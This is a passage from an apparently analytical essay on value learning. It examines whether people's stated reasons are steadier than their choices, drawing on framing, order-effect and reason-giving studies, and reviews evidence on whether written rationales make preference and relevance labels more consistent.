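The two explanations have different consequences for a value learner. If compatibility is right, a juror asked which parent to deny custody might cite the travel, while one asked which parent to award it might mention only the close relationship. If accentuation is right, both jurors could give the same reasons, and the question would change only how much those reasons count. The stated reasons would then stay fairly stable across framings even though the choices changed.

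In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) still defend compatibility, arguing that the old descriptions no longer work because people now judge the parents' features differently. They had people rate each feature from −5 to 5 as a quality in a parent. Average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child, both neutral in the original pilot tests, now seemed clearly good, which made Parent A more attractive. Work-related travel was a serious drawback in the late 1980s, neutral in 2017 and a drawback again in 2022. When Shafir and Cheek rewrote the parents to restore the original balance, 71% awarded custody to the new Parent B and 57% denied it to the same parent, for a total of 128. A second rewritten version gave a total of 119.

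Both new experiments were preregistered and had more than 550 participants, so I see little reason to doubt that the effect can occur.

The effect may still depend on picking the right features, since the original descriptions no longer produce it, even in Shafir and Cheek's own studies. The ratings also suggest that the features people count against a parent can change within a few years, at least across different samples.

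### Reasons that crowd each other out

Query theory comes closer to testing stated reasons, because its authors had people write down their thoughts. The psychologists Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain the endowment effect. People who have just received a mug typically want at least twice as much money to part with it as other people would give up to get one. The theory explains the gap in four steps:

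1. To value something, people put a series of questions, or queries, to their own memory, such as "Why keep the mug?" and "Why take the money?"
2. They deal with these queries one at a time.
3. The situation affects which query comes first. Owners start with reasons to keep the mug, and people without one start with reasons to prefer the money.
4. Recalling answers to one query makes answers to the next harder to recall, so the first query yields more reasons and has more influence on the price.

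Suppose an owner and a non-owner have the same eight reasons in memory, four for the mug and four for the money, but each recalls three for the option they consider first and only two for the other. The owner considers the mug first and lists three reasons for it and two for the money, while the non-owner considers the money first and lists three for it and two for the mug. Their stated reasons differ even though the reasons in memory are the same.

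Researchers measure the order of such a list with this score:

score = 2 × (median position of reasons against − median position of reasons for) / number of reasons

The score is 1 if every reason for the mug comes before every reason against it, and −1 if the order is reversed. If someone lists reasons for the mug in positions 1, 2 and 4 and reasons against it in positions 3 and 5, the median positions are 2 and 4, so the score is 2 × (4 − 2)/5 = 0.8. In the mug research, the average score was 0.62 for sellers and 0.26 for buyers.

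These scores alone don't show that the order of the reasons affects the price, since people might settle on a price and then list reasons to suit it. To test this, Johnson and colleagues had people answer the two queries in the reverse of the usual order, and the endowment effect disappeared. Just changing the order of the queries also produced a similar gap in prices among people who didn't own the item.

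Elke Weber and colleagues found the same pattern in 2007 with gift certificates. People are less patient when someone asks them to delay a certificate they could have now than when someone offers to bring a later one forward. Reversing the usual order in which people list their reasons for having it now and their reasons for waiting removed this difference too.

These experiments count against premise 3, that reasons vary less than preferences. The frame changed which reasons people listed, and it seems to have affected the price through those reasons. But the experiments also suggest that a learner could counter this effect by asking for reasons on both sides, in one order on Monday and the other on Friday, and combining the lists.

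Query theory concerns what people retrieve from memory, as in the mug case, but Nora's card shows her all the patients' features, so the theory makes no direct prediction about her. The order in which she reads the rows might still affect her attention in a similar way.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

A general principle should be harder to change than a list of thoughts about a mug, especially among professional philosophers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path.

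Many philosophers explain the difference between Push and Switch with the doctrine of double effect. It holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than doing so as a foreseen side effect of saving them. The death is a means in Push and a side effect in Switch.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of such cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. Those who see Push first tend to condemn both acts, while those who see Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch but still condemn the push. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that 73% of philosophers rated the two acts alike in one order and 54% in the other.

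At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether using a death as a means is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a death as a means is worse, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The researchers also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to treat the cases differently, 70% endorsed double effect, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among people with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

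Schwitzgebel concludes that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then picked a principle to match. Non-philosophers' answers about the principle didn't depend on the order, perhaps because many of them didn't connect it with the cases. If so, philosophical training may make it easier to fit a principle to a verdict.

Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the post, objected that looking for the principle behind one's judgments about cases is a good way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way could be true, but that people's principles depended on a factor they wouldn't endorse. This suggests that their verdicts did not come from a consistent principle.

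### A larger study, with a different answer

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants saw a third case, Drop, instead of Push. In Drop, you pull a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. The death is still a means, but you never touch the victim.

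The order again affected verdicts. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch alike when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long to answer but showed the same order effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases were no less affected by order than the rest, so a learner can't find out which views are stable just by asking people.

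This time, the order hardly affected philosophers' support for double effect. Support was 59% with Switch first and 62% with Push or Drop first, a small difference in the unexpected direction. Among non-philosophers, support also rose, from 51% to 58%, when Push or Drop came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have no explanation for this.

Other features of the cases did affect principles. Non-philosophers were more likely to endorse double effect after seeing Push (60%) than after seeing Drop (50%), even though the doctrine treats the two cases the same way, because in both the death is a means. The physical contact in Push probably made it seem much worse than Switch, and double effect was a convenient way to explain the difference. Philosophers also shifted on a principle about whether it is better or worse to harm someone face to face. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% called the face-to-face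 harm better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009), Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and colleagues asked participants whether it was permissible to sacrifice one man to save a larger number of people. They varied the race suggested by the man's name, which most people would say is irrelevant. Political liberals were more likely to endorse the principle of saving the greater number when the man had a stereotypically white American name than when he had a stereotypically Black American one. More conservative participants showed no such difference. In another experiment, they asked about military attacks that unintentionally killed civilians, and conservatives were more accepting when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American.

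When liberals saw both versions of the sacrifice case one after the other, the name affected their first answer, and they then gave the same answer in the second case. They seem to have regarded the principle as general once they had stated it. A learner that checked their consistency within one session would find a stable principle, though they might have stated a different one if they had seen the other case first.

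### Verdicts and principles compared

Both boxcar studies recorded each participant's verdicts and principles, so we can roughly compare how much order affects each. If the two groups given different orders are otherwise alike, the difference between their percentages is the minimum share of people whose answer depends on the order.

| Philosophers in each study | Rated the cases alike: Switch first / Push or Drop first | Endorsed double effect: Switch first / Push or Drop first |
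|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 54% / 73% | 62% / 46% |
| 2015 | about 39% / 53% | 59% / 62% |

In the 2012 study, order shifted verdicts by 19 points and endorsement of the principle by 16, so endorsement was only slightly steadier. In the 2015 study, order shifted verdicts by about 14 points and endorsement by 3 in the wrong direction. The 2015 figures for verdicts combine separate results for ethicists and other philosophers, on the assumption that the two orders were equally common in each group.

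The later result is better evidence for stable principles, since its 95% confidence interval excludes a shift of more than 6 points in the predicted direction. But the 14-point shift in verdicts has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the difference between verdicts and principles could be small. Only 66 philosophers in the 2015 study answered under conditions close to those of 2012 and didn't know about the earlier research, and their answers are compatible with a 16-point shift. The question about double effect also came after two unrelated cases, so the influence of the order may have faded by then. And a small gap between groups can hide larger changes in individuals if some people move towards the principle and others move away.

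Changing the wording affected verdicts much more than changing the order did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave participants versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on such problems found a small to moderate effect on average, but it includes many kinds of risky choices, such as ones about money, so it is only a rough baseline for moral judgments. Neither the meta-analysis nor the 2015 study measured whether the wording also changed people's reasons, which a value learner would need to know.

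### What people mention and what they would accept

Defenders of reasons can reply that a frame changes which considerations people mention, but not which ones they would accept. In Dietrich and List's terms, it changes what is salient. The philosopher Sam Rickless suggested something like this in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. People who see Switch first may notice that you are diverting an existing threat, while people who see Push first may notice that you are actively doing something to the victim, though either group could accept both considerations.

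A related defence is that the order of cases is sometimes relevant. Someone might learn something about Switch from seeing Push first. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) argues that order effects don't establish that intuitive judgments are unreliable. This defence is less convincing when the only change is a victim's name or the choice between "saved" and "die".

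The mug experiments fit the claim about mentioning and accepting well, because an owner who lists reasons to keep the mug would probably agree that money is useful. The 2012 boxcar study fits it badly. The philosophers read a description of double effect, so they didn't have to think of it themselves, but their answers about whether the distinction mattered still depended on the order. The 2015 study supports the defenders on order, but not on the choice between Push and Drop.

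Researchers could test the claim directly with Nora's two patients:

1. Half the participants see the card under the heading "Waiting list and prognosis" and half under "Family and prognosis". They choose a patient and write down their reasons.
2. The researchers combine the reasons from both groups into one list and add a few that hardly anyone should accept, such as a surname early in the alphabet.
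3. Every participant marks whether each item favors A, favors B or doesn't matter, and how much it matters.
4. A week later, half of each group repeats the task under the same heading and half under the other one.

If the defenders are right, the headings will change the reasons people give in step 1 but not the marks they make in step 3. The bad reasons in step 2 help catch people who approve of everything on the list, because their answers would look perfectly stable but be useless to a learner. Step 4 separates the effect of the heading from ordinary inconsistency. If people change 20% of their marks under the same heading and 22% under the other heading, the heading accounts for only about two percentage points.

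The heading could still change the ratings of how much each item matters. Nora might agree under both headings that children count in favor of B and life-years in favor of A, but give the children more weight when the heading mentions family. The learner would then get a different answer about who should have the kidney, even though she accepted the same reasons both times.

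## Whether giving reasons makes a judgment steadier

In the test with the two headings, people write down their reasons, which could change their judgments. Explaining her choice might make Nora think harder and notice the heading's influence. But she might also settle on whatever reason is easiest to put into words, and choose accordingly. A value learner that asked for her reasons would then be recording a judgment that its question had changed.

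### Explaining a choice under one wording

Many psychologists have assumed that people who explain a choice are less affected by framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, found that this assumption was based on a few experiments with conflicting results.

In 1991, Miller and Fagley gave people one version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, along with some choices between gambles for money, and asked half of them for a rationale. The wording had a significant effect only on people who gave no rationale. But several problems produced no framing effect in either group, which left little for the rationales to reduce, and one produced an effect only among people who gave a rationale.

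Two studies by Takemura seem to conflict. In the 1994 study, people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In the 1993 study, 54% of those who justified their choices gambled when the wording mentioned gains, and 81% did when it mentioned losses. Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect, because most people gambled under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir do, and I think they are right, because a shift of 27 percentage points matters even when the majority choice stays the same.

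Sieck and Yates found in 1997 that justification weakened the framing effect in the disease problem, but only when people had to think about the problem for 50 minutes before choosing. Even then, the share who took the certain option differed by 18 points between the two wordings. The delay may also have weakened the effect because people forgot the wording.

LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a larger experiment with 365 students and seven problems. Each student saw only one version of a problem, and half had to give a brief rationale for every choice. All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% gambled when the options mentioned lives saved and 68% when they mentioned deaths. Giving a rationale significantly changed the effect in only one problem, a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, where it made the effect larger. With seven problems, one such result could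 easily be chance.

This is the best evidence of the four, and it suggests that giving a brief rationale does little to reduce framing effects. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because showing that one framing effect is smaller than another takes far more people than showing that an effect exists.

It also isn't obvious why a rationale should help. Nora sees only one heading, and if she thinks longer about a card headed "Family and prognosis", she may just think longer about families. In Igou and Bless's *More thought*, framing effects were larger among people who spent more time on the decision. Talking the problem over may not help either. Milch (2008) found that groups of people who already knew each other showed about the same framing effect in a risky choice as individuals.

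### Answering under both wordings

In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir showed 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. They measured how much each student enjoyed effortful thinking, but didn't ask for reasons this time. Of the students who enjoyed it more, 79% chose the same option both times, compared with 65% of the others.

The wording affected both groups' first answers to the same extent, so this result does not show that thinking protects people from framing. Overall, 25% gambled if they first read about lives saved, and 57% if they first read about deaths. The keener thinkers were more likely to notice that they had already seen the same problem, or a very similar one, and to repeat their answer.

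Across both rounds, 28% of students switched answers, three-quarters of them in the direction expected from the wording. The net difference between the two wordings was therefore 21 − 7 = 14 points, less than half the 32-point difference in the first answers. People who see both versions within an hour can simply repeat their first answer, which hides the effect of the first wording, as with the liberals in the sacrifice cases. A longer gap makes this less likely. When Levin and colleagues separated the two versions by a week, people who enjoyed thinking were no more consistent than anyone else.

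Some experimenters have had more success by putting both descriptions into one scenario. The mug experiments also reduced the effect of ownership by telling people which side to consider first. A general request for reasons does neither, so people can still start with the side that the frame emphasizes.

Expecting to give reasons can even make a choice more sensitive to its context. In 1989, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson studied the compromise and attraction effects. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a change in the available options puts it in the middle. For example, a mid-priced camera may sell better once the shop also stocks a more expensive one. In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse one is available. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. A middle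 option, or one that is clearly better than another, is easy to defend even if the buyer would not otherwise have wanted it.

### Jam, courses and posters

Timothy Wilson, who co-wrote *Telling More Than We Can Know*, suspected that giving reasons could distort a judgment even without a misleading frame. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of students who didn't analyze the jams correlated 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.11 for students who did.

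In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. As in the first, those who analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion, here meaning other students' evaluations. So did those who had to evaluate every attribute of every course, apparently because so much evaluation made the courses look more alike.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives two reasons to be cautious about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the flavors. In an early version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to show much. Students may also have matched their ratings to their reasons because they thought someone would check.

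A more basic objection is that nobody has to like the jam that experts like. If giving reasons makes you prefer a different jam and you go on enjoying it, no harm has been done. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used people's own later satisfaction as the test:

1. Forty-three women looked at five posters. Two were paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break".
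2. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The rest wrote about their studies and career plans.
3. Everyone rated the posters. The experimenter then unexpectedly offered each woman a poster to keep and left the room while she picked one.
4. An average of 25 days later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether she had hung the poster, whether she planned to keep it, how much she liked it and how much money she would want for it.

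| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking for the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took a painting home | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (in standard scores, where 0 is average) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

A wish to look consistent explains these results less easily, because the experimenter had told the women that they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and had thrown the sheets away before the women rated the posters.

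At first, the women who gave reasons liked the poster they picked as much as the others liked theirs, but their satisfaction later fell. Wilson and colleagues suggest that giving reasons changed how much weight the women put on different features, and that they gradually returned to their usual way of judging pictures once the poster was on the wall.

This would also explain why Wilson's earlier research found that attitudes people express after analyzing their reasons are poor guides to what they do later. The mismatch is most likely when some time passes between expressing the attitude and acting. In the poster study, ratings predicted choices made a few minutes later about equally well in both groups. If Nora wrote down her reasons and then chose between patients on the same afternoon, a learner could find that her reasons closely matched her choices and still have a poor guide to her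 choices next month.

The study is small, and one result doesn't fit the explanation well. If giving reasons makes people less satisfied by leading them to the wrong poster, women who gave reasons but still took a painting should have been as satisfied as those who took a painting without giving reasons. Their satisfaction averaged −0.10, compared with +0.23 for the women who gave no reasons. The women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, as the explanation predicts, but the experimenters reached only six of them.

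### Reasons that are easy to put into words

The proposed mechanism builds on Nisbett and Wilson's account of where reasons come from. When people explain why they like a picture, they give reasons that are easy to say and sound sensible, then infer from those reasons how much they like it.

Suppose a buyer's liking for a Monet haystack depends on four things: the mood of the painting (+3), the way the light falls (+2), the dull subject (−1) and some colors she doesn't care for (−1). The total is +3, so she likes it. But if she finds the mood and the light hard to describe, she will mention only the subject and the colors, which add up to −2. Both are real reasons of hers, but they are a biased sample of the four.

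The women's notes on the posters fit this account. On average, they wrote about twice as many reasons for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 and 0.92), although the women who gave no reasons didn't much like those posters. For the paintings, the numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20). An assistant judged how much liking each woman's reasons implied, and these judgments correlated 0.93 on average with the ratings she gave afterwards.

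A biased sample of reasons won't change a person's judgment if the reasons happen to support it. For example, someone who loves a painting for its mood might say she loves it for its colors. She would be wrong about why she loves the painting, but she would still love it.

Giving reasons could also make people less consistent from one case to the next. In *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996) had people rate how much they liked 64 cartoon faces, which varied in six features, such as a straight or crooked nose. A second study used 60 yearbook photographs. People who analyzed their reasons gave less consistent weight to the features. This could happen if the nose is easiest to mention for one face and the eyes are easiest for the next.

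Inconsistent weights would be a problem for a learner that fits a single set of weights to all of Nora's choices, as in the earlier example with children and crimes. If the weight she gives to each child depends on which features she has just been writing about, asking for her reasons would make the learner's estimate less reliable.

### Knowledge, and things that are hard to describe

Giving reasons seems to change people's judgments less when they know more about the subject. In a 1989 study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analyzing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not.

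The poster study found a similar pattern. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.6, compared with 7.4 for those who didn't. Among women who had taken more courses, the ratings were 6.5 and 6.3. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak (p = 0.10), and art courses had no detectable effect on which poster the women took home.

Wilson and colleagues think knowledge helps because it makes a person's beliefs more uniform. If all five of Nora's considerations favor patient B, any three that come to mind will favor B. If three favor B and two favor A, the three that are easiest to state may well include both that favor A. Giving reasons should therefore matter most when someone's view is not well formed or her feelings and beliefs already disagree.

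Knowledge doesn't seem to give the same protection against framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite several studies in which experts were as susceptible as novices. An expert may have well-organized reasons and still draw on different ones when the framing changes.

The other condition is that the things that matter are easy to describe. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are only a few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones.

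Research on choosing a car suggests the same thing. An experiment with almost 400 people found that they chose no better after a few minutes of distraction than after conscious thought, contrary to what some psychologists had claimed. About 60% chose the best option whichever method they used. In other studies, most people picked the car that scored highest on the features they had called important, whether they deliberated, solved anagrams or chose at once. These studies compared ways of thinking and didn't test written reasons. But they described the cars as lists of features such as mileage and trunk space, which are much easier to put into words than the appeal of a Monet.

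### When to ask

Nora's card describes the patients in words, as the lists described the cars, so asking her to explain her choice is less likely to mislead her than asking her to explain a choice of poster. It could still mislead her if she has never thought about who should get a kidney, or if her choice depends on something she finds hard to express, such as a sense that one patient has been unlucky. A learner should be more careful about asking why she prefers certain music or a particular nurse.

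Asking her for a brief explanation under the same heading probably won't reduce any influence the heading had on her. Asking for reasons on both sides, or showing her both descriptions at once, is more likely to help. If she has to defend her choice to someone, she may favor the patient who is easier to defend. If her choice was recorded wrongly, arguing for the recorded choice may move her towards it, as happened when Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to political surveys.

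Wilson and colleagues found that focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes the way explaining it does. They also mention a study in which analyzing reasons on four occasions changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once. Interviewing Nora repeatedly may therefore give a learner a fuller list of her considerations without undoing the effect that asking for them has on her attitudes.

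A change that follows from giving reasons is not always bad. Wilson and colleagues say it could be useful to examine the reasons behind a racial prejudice, even if the attitude shifts only for a while. A learner can't rely on people's memory of their earlier view to tell whether a shift has lasted, as Bem and McConnell's students showed. It should record Nora's choice before it mentions reasons, then have her choose again some weeks later without asking her to explain. The same precautions apply to annotators who write a rationale for each label.

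## Whether written rationales make annotators' preference labels more consistent

Developers who ask annotators for rationales usually hope to get more consistent labels, which could mean any of three things:

- Two annotators give the same label to the same pair of answers.
- One annotator gives the same label when she sees the pair again.
- The labels match a known correct answer.

Written rationales can make annotators agree more with each other without making each annotator more consistent or her labels truer to her preferences. Suppose half the annotators like short answers, half like long ones, and each follows her own taste 90% of the time. An annotator who sees a pair twice repeats her label 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two annotators picked at random agree 82% of the time if they share a taste and 18% if they don't, or about 50% overall. The developer then has everyone write about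 how thorough each answer is, and the annotators who like short answers start picking long ones, again 90% of the time. Agreement between annotators rises from 50% to 82%, but each annotator still repeats her own label 82% of the time, and the labels from those who like short answers no longer reflect what they like.

### How consistent preference labels are

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers also calculated kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would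 predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and a pair of answers could have more than one. Length was the most common, at 38% of the disputed pairs they checked in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Other common causes were formatting (20% and 32%), vague requests (20% and 22%), taste in creative writing (14% and 22%) and mistakes in the answers (14% and 24%). The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. However, they assigned the causes themselves, and the annotators may have had other reasons.

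Retests can show how much of the disagreement in preference labels comes from annotators being inconsistent with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight, but with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 77%, even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent. In some of the other 24, the person may have called the answers about equal the second time, so at most 32%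 were reversals.

A person who gives her usual answer 80% of the time gives the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two equally consistent people with identical tastes also agree with each other 68% of the time. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) cites several studies in which annotators agreed on 60% to 75% of pairs. If the retest figure is typical, annotators could disagree that often even if they all wanted the same thing from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' categories suggest that tastes do differ, but to measure how much, the same people would have to label the same pairs twice.

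The retest doesn't show whether written rationales make labels more consistent, because participants could choose whether to write notes. In response to the inconsistency, the study tested its reward model only on strong preferences, which gives cleaner data but leaves out informative close calls.

### Rationales for judging web pages

The most direct evidence that rationales improve labels comes from research on search engines. To check whether an engine ranks relevant pages highly, researchers have people judge whether each page is relevant to a search. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested whether workers would judge better if they had to support each judgment with a passage from the page. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes the same experiment more fully.

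Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 700 pages on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". The researchers compared three versions of the task, with five judgments per page in each:

1. The worker only gives a label.
2. The worker gives a label and copies two or three sentences from the page that support it.
3. One worker gives a label and an excerpt. Four others see both, then confirm or change the label.

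They checked the labels against official judgments from an earlier search engine evaluation. The table shows the results after they merged the four categories into relevant and not relevant.

| Version of the task | Agreement between workers (kappa) | Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of five workers, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.61 | 65% | 84% |
| Label and excerpt | 0.79 | 80% | 92% |
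| Label and excerpt, then review | 0.85 | 85% (with one reviewer) | 96% (with four reviewers) |

The gain in the second row came from the requirement alone, because the researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took about as long with the excerpt (29 seconds) as without it (27 seconds). In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, who introduced this kind of rationale in 2007, annotators took twice as long when they highlighted the supporting phrases in film reviews.

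In the third version, the excerpts also helped other people find mistakes. One worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" for someone who wanted to adopt a dog, but copied a passage saying the dogs listed there needed new homes. A reviewer noticed the mismatch and corrected the label. Reviewers fixed 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. Wu's annotators, by contrast, rarely noticed that their own label had been swapped. The reviewers' high agreement with each other is less impressive than their accuracy, because they had all seen the same label and excerpt.

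The pilot study showed that agreement among workers does not guarantee accuracy. The workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, who judged the pages without seeing their answers, but all of them disagreed with the official judgments. The researchers never found out why and used a different set of official judgments for the main study. They suspect they could have explained the disagreement if the official judges had left rationales.

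### Better judgment or fewer careless workers

The excerpt requirement could have raised accuracy by driving away careless workers, without improving anyone else's judgment. Workers who only have to click can earn more per hour by answering at random. If they also have to find a plausible excerpt, cheating takes about as much effort as doing the job. Kutlu and colleagues expected this to discourage cheating. They also didn't use the usual protections, such as trick questions and minimum approval ratings, so nothing kept careless workers out of the label-only task.

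Suppose careful workers are right 80% of the time whether or not they must give an excerpt, and half the answers in the label-only task are random guesses, which are right 50% of the time. Accuracy in that task is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If the excerpt requirement leads everyone who guesses to quit, then even with no improvement in anyone's judgment, accuracy rises to 80%, as it did in the experiment.

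However, if that many random labels had been spread evenly over the pages, kappa in the label-only task could have been no higher than 0.25. It was 0.61, so random clicking probably isn't the whole explanation. Careless workers could still have agreed with each other, and often been wrong, if they took the same shortcut, such as calling a page relevant whenever it contained the search words.

Kutlu and colleagues checked whether the excerpt task had attracted more experienced workers. It hadn't, and accuracy rose from 63% to 78.5% among experienced workers and from 61.5% to 74.7% among the rest. The check used less than half of the judgments because the researchers had lost the other data. It also doesn't rule out that the careless workers in each group left. The researchers acknowledge that both tasks paid the same, so workers who expected the excerpts to slow them down could have avoided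 or abandoned that version.

A statistical method that gives less weight to unreliable workers raised the accuracy of five workers from 84% to 86% in the label-only task but left it at 92% in the excerpt task. The lack of improvement in the excerpt task is a hint that some screening did occur, perhaps leaving fewer bad answers to discount.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. A kappa of 0.61 means that any two workers agreed on at least 80% of pages. At that level of agreement, if each worker is right 65% of the time, a simple majority of five can be right on at most 78% of pages, but the reported figure is 84%. The researchers took the vote on the four-point scale and merged the categories afterwards, which may explain some of the gap. The effect has the same direction on every measure, but its exact size is uncertain.

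### From excerpts to reasons

A copied excerpt is more limited than a reason in the annotator's own words. It is good evidence that a page is relevant, but it can't show that a page is irrelevant, since the useful part may be elsewhere on the page. It also can't express a consideration that isn't in the text, such as that an answer is too long for the question.

Kutlu and colleagues describe two studies in which workers justified their labels in their own words. Chang and colleagues (2017) found that the justifications alone did not make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify an answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsider. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more labels raised it more.

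Labels aren't consistently more reliable when different people support them with similar reasons. In the web page experiment, discarding the workers whose excerpts didn't resemble anyone else's raised accuracy with five workers from 92% to 96%. But the same method lowered accuracy in a later project, for which Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments (*Crowd vs. Expert*, 2018).

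### Criteria and reasons for preference labels

Quan tested whether people agree more about which chatbot answer is better if they think about specific criteria first. He randomly divided 200 pairs of creative or other texts into two groups. For the first group, three annotators chose the better text in each pair. For the second, the annotators first scored the texts on five criteria (fit with the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) and then gave an overall preference.

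In Quan's study, annotators agreed more on the separate criteria than when they chose directly. Scoring the criteria first also raised agreement on the overall preference. But with only about 100 pairs in each group, a rise of less than roughly nine percentage points could easily be chance. All the annotators used the same five criteria, so they may have agreed more because they were applying Quan's standard instead of their own. He didn't test whether they would give the same answers later.

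de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, looked at whether annotators' reasons are related to their agreement. They recruited 300 people to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred except where the person pointed the mouse, so the researchers could see what she read. After each choice, she picked a reason from a menu: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other.

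Agreement was low, at 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The link between reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The paper describes this as a test of whether annotators who share a reason agree more often, but the four degrees of freedom fit a test of whether annotators who pick some reasons agree more often than those who pick others. The paper also says the p-value was corrected for multiple comparisons, but it matches the test statistic without correction. Applying one would weaken the result further.

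A menu like this couldn't reveal much anyway. "More helpful" repeats the question, and two people who both tick "more accurate" may have different facts in mind. The reason also couldn't have helped the annotator choose, because she picked the reason afterwards.

### Lawyers with and without a scoring sheet

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 practising lawyers' overall judgments with their scores on explicit criteria. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. They instructed it to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version for each task, varying qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. For some tasks, the lawyers chose which of two versions they preferred. For others, they scored each version with a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points,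 which other legal experts had written in advance.

The lawyers preferred the version meant to be better in 67% of direct comparisons. That version scored higher on the rubrics only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric. The rubrics may have missed differences in quality because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

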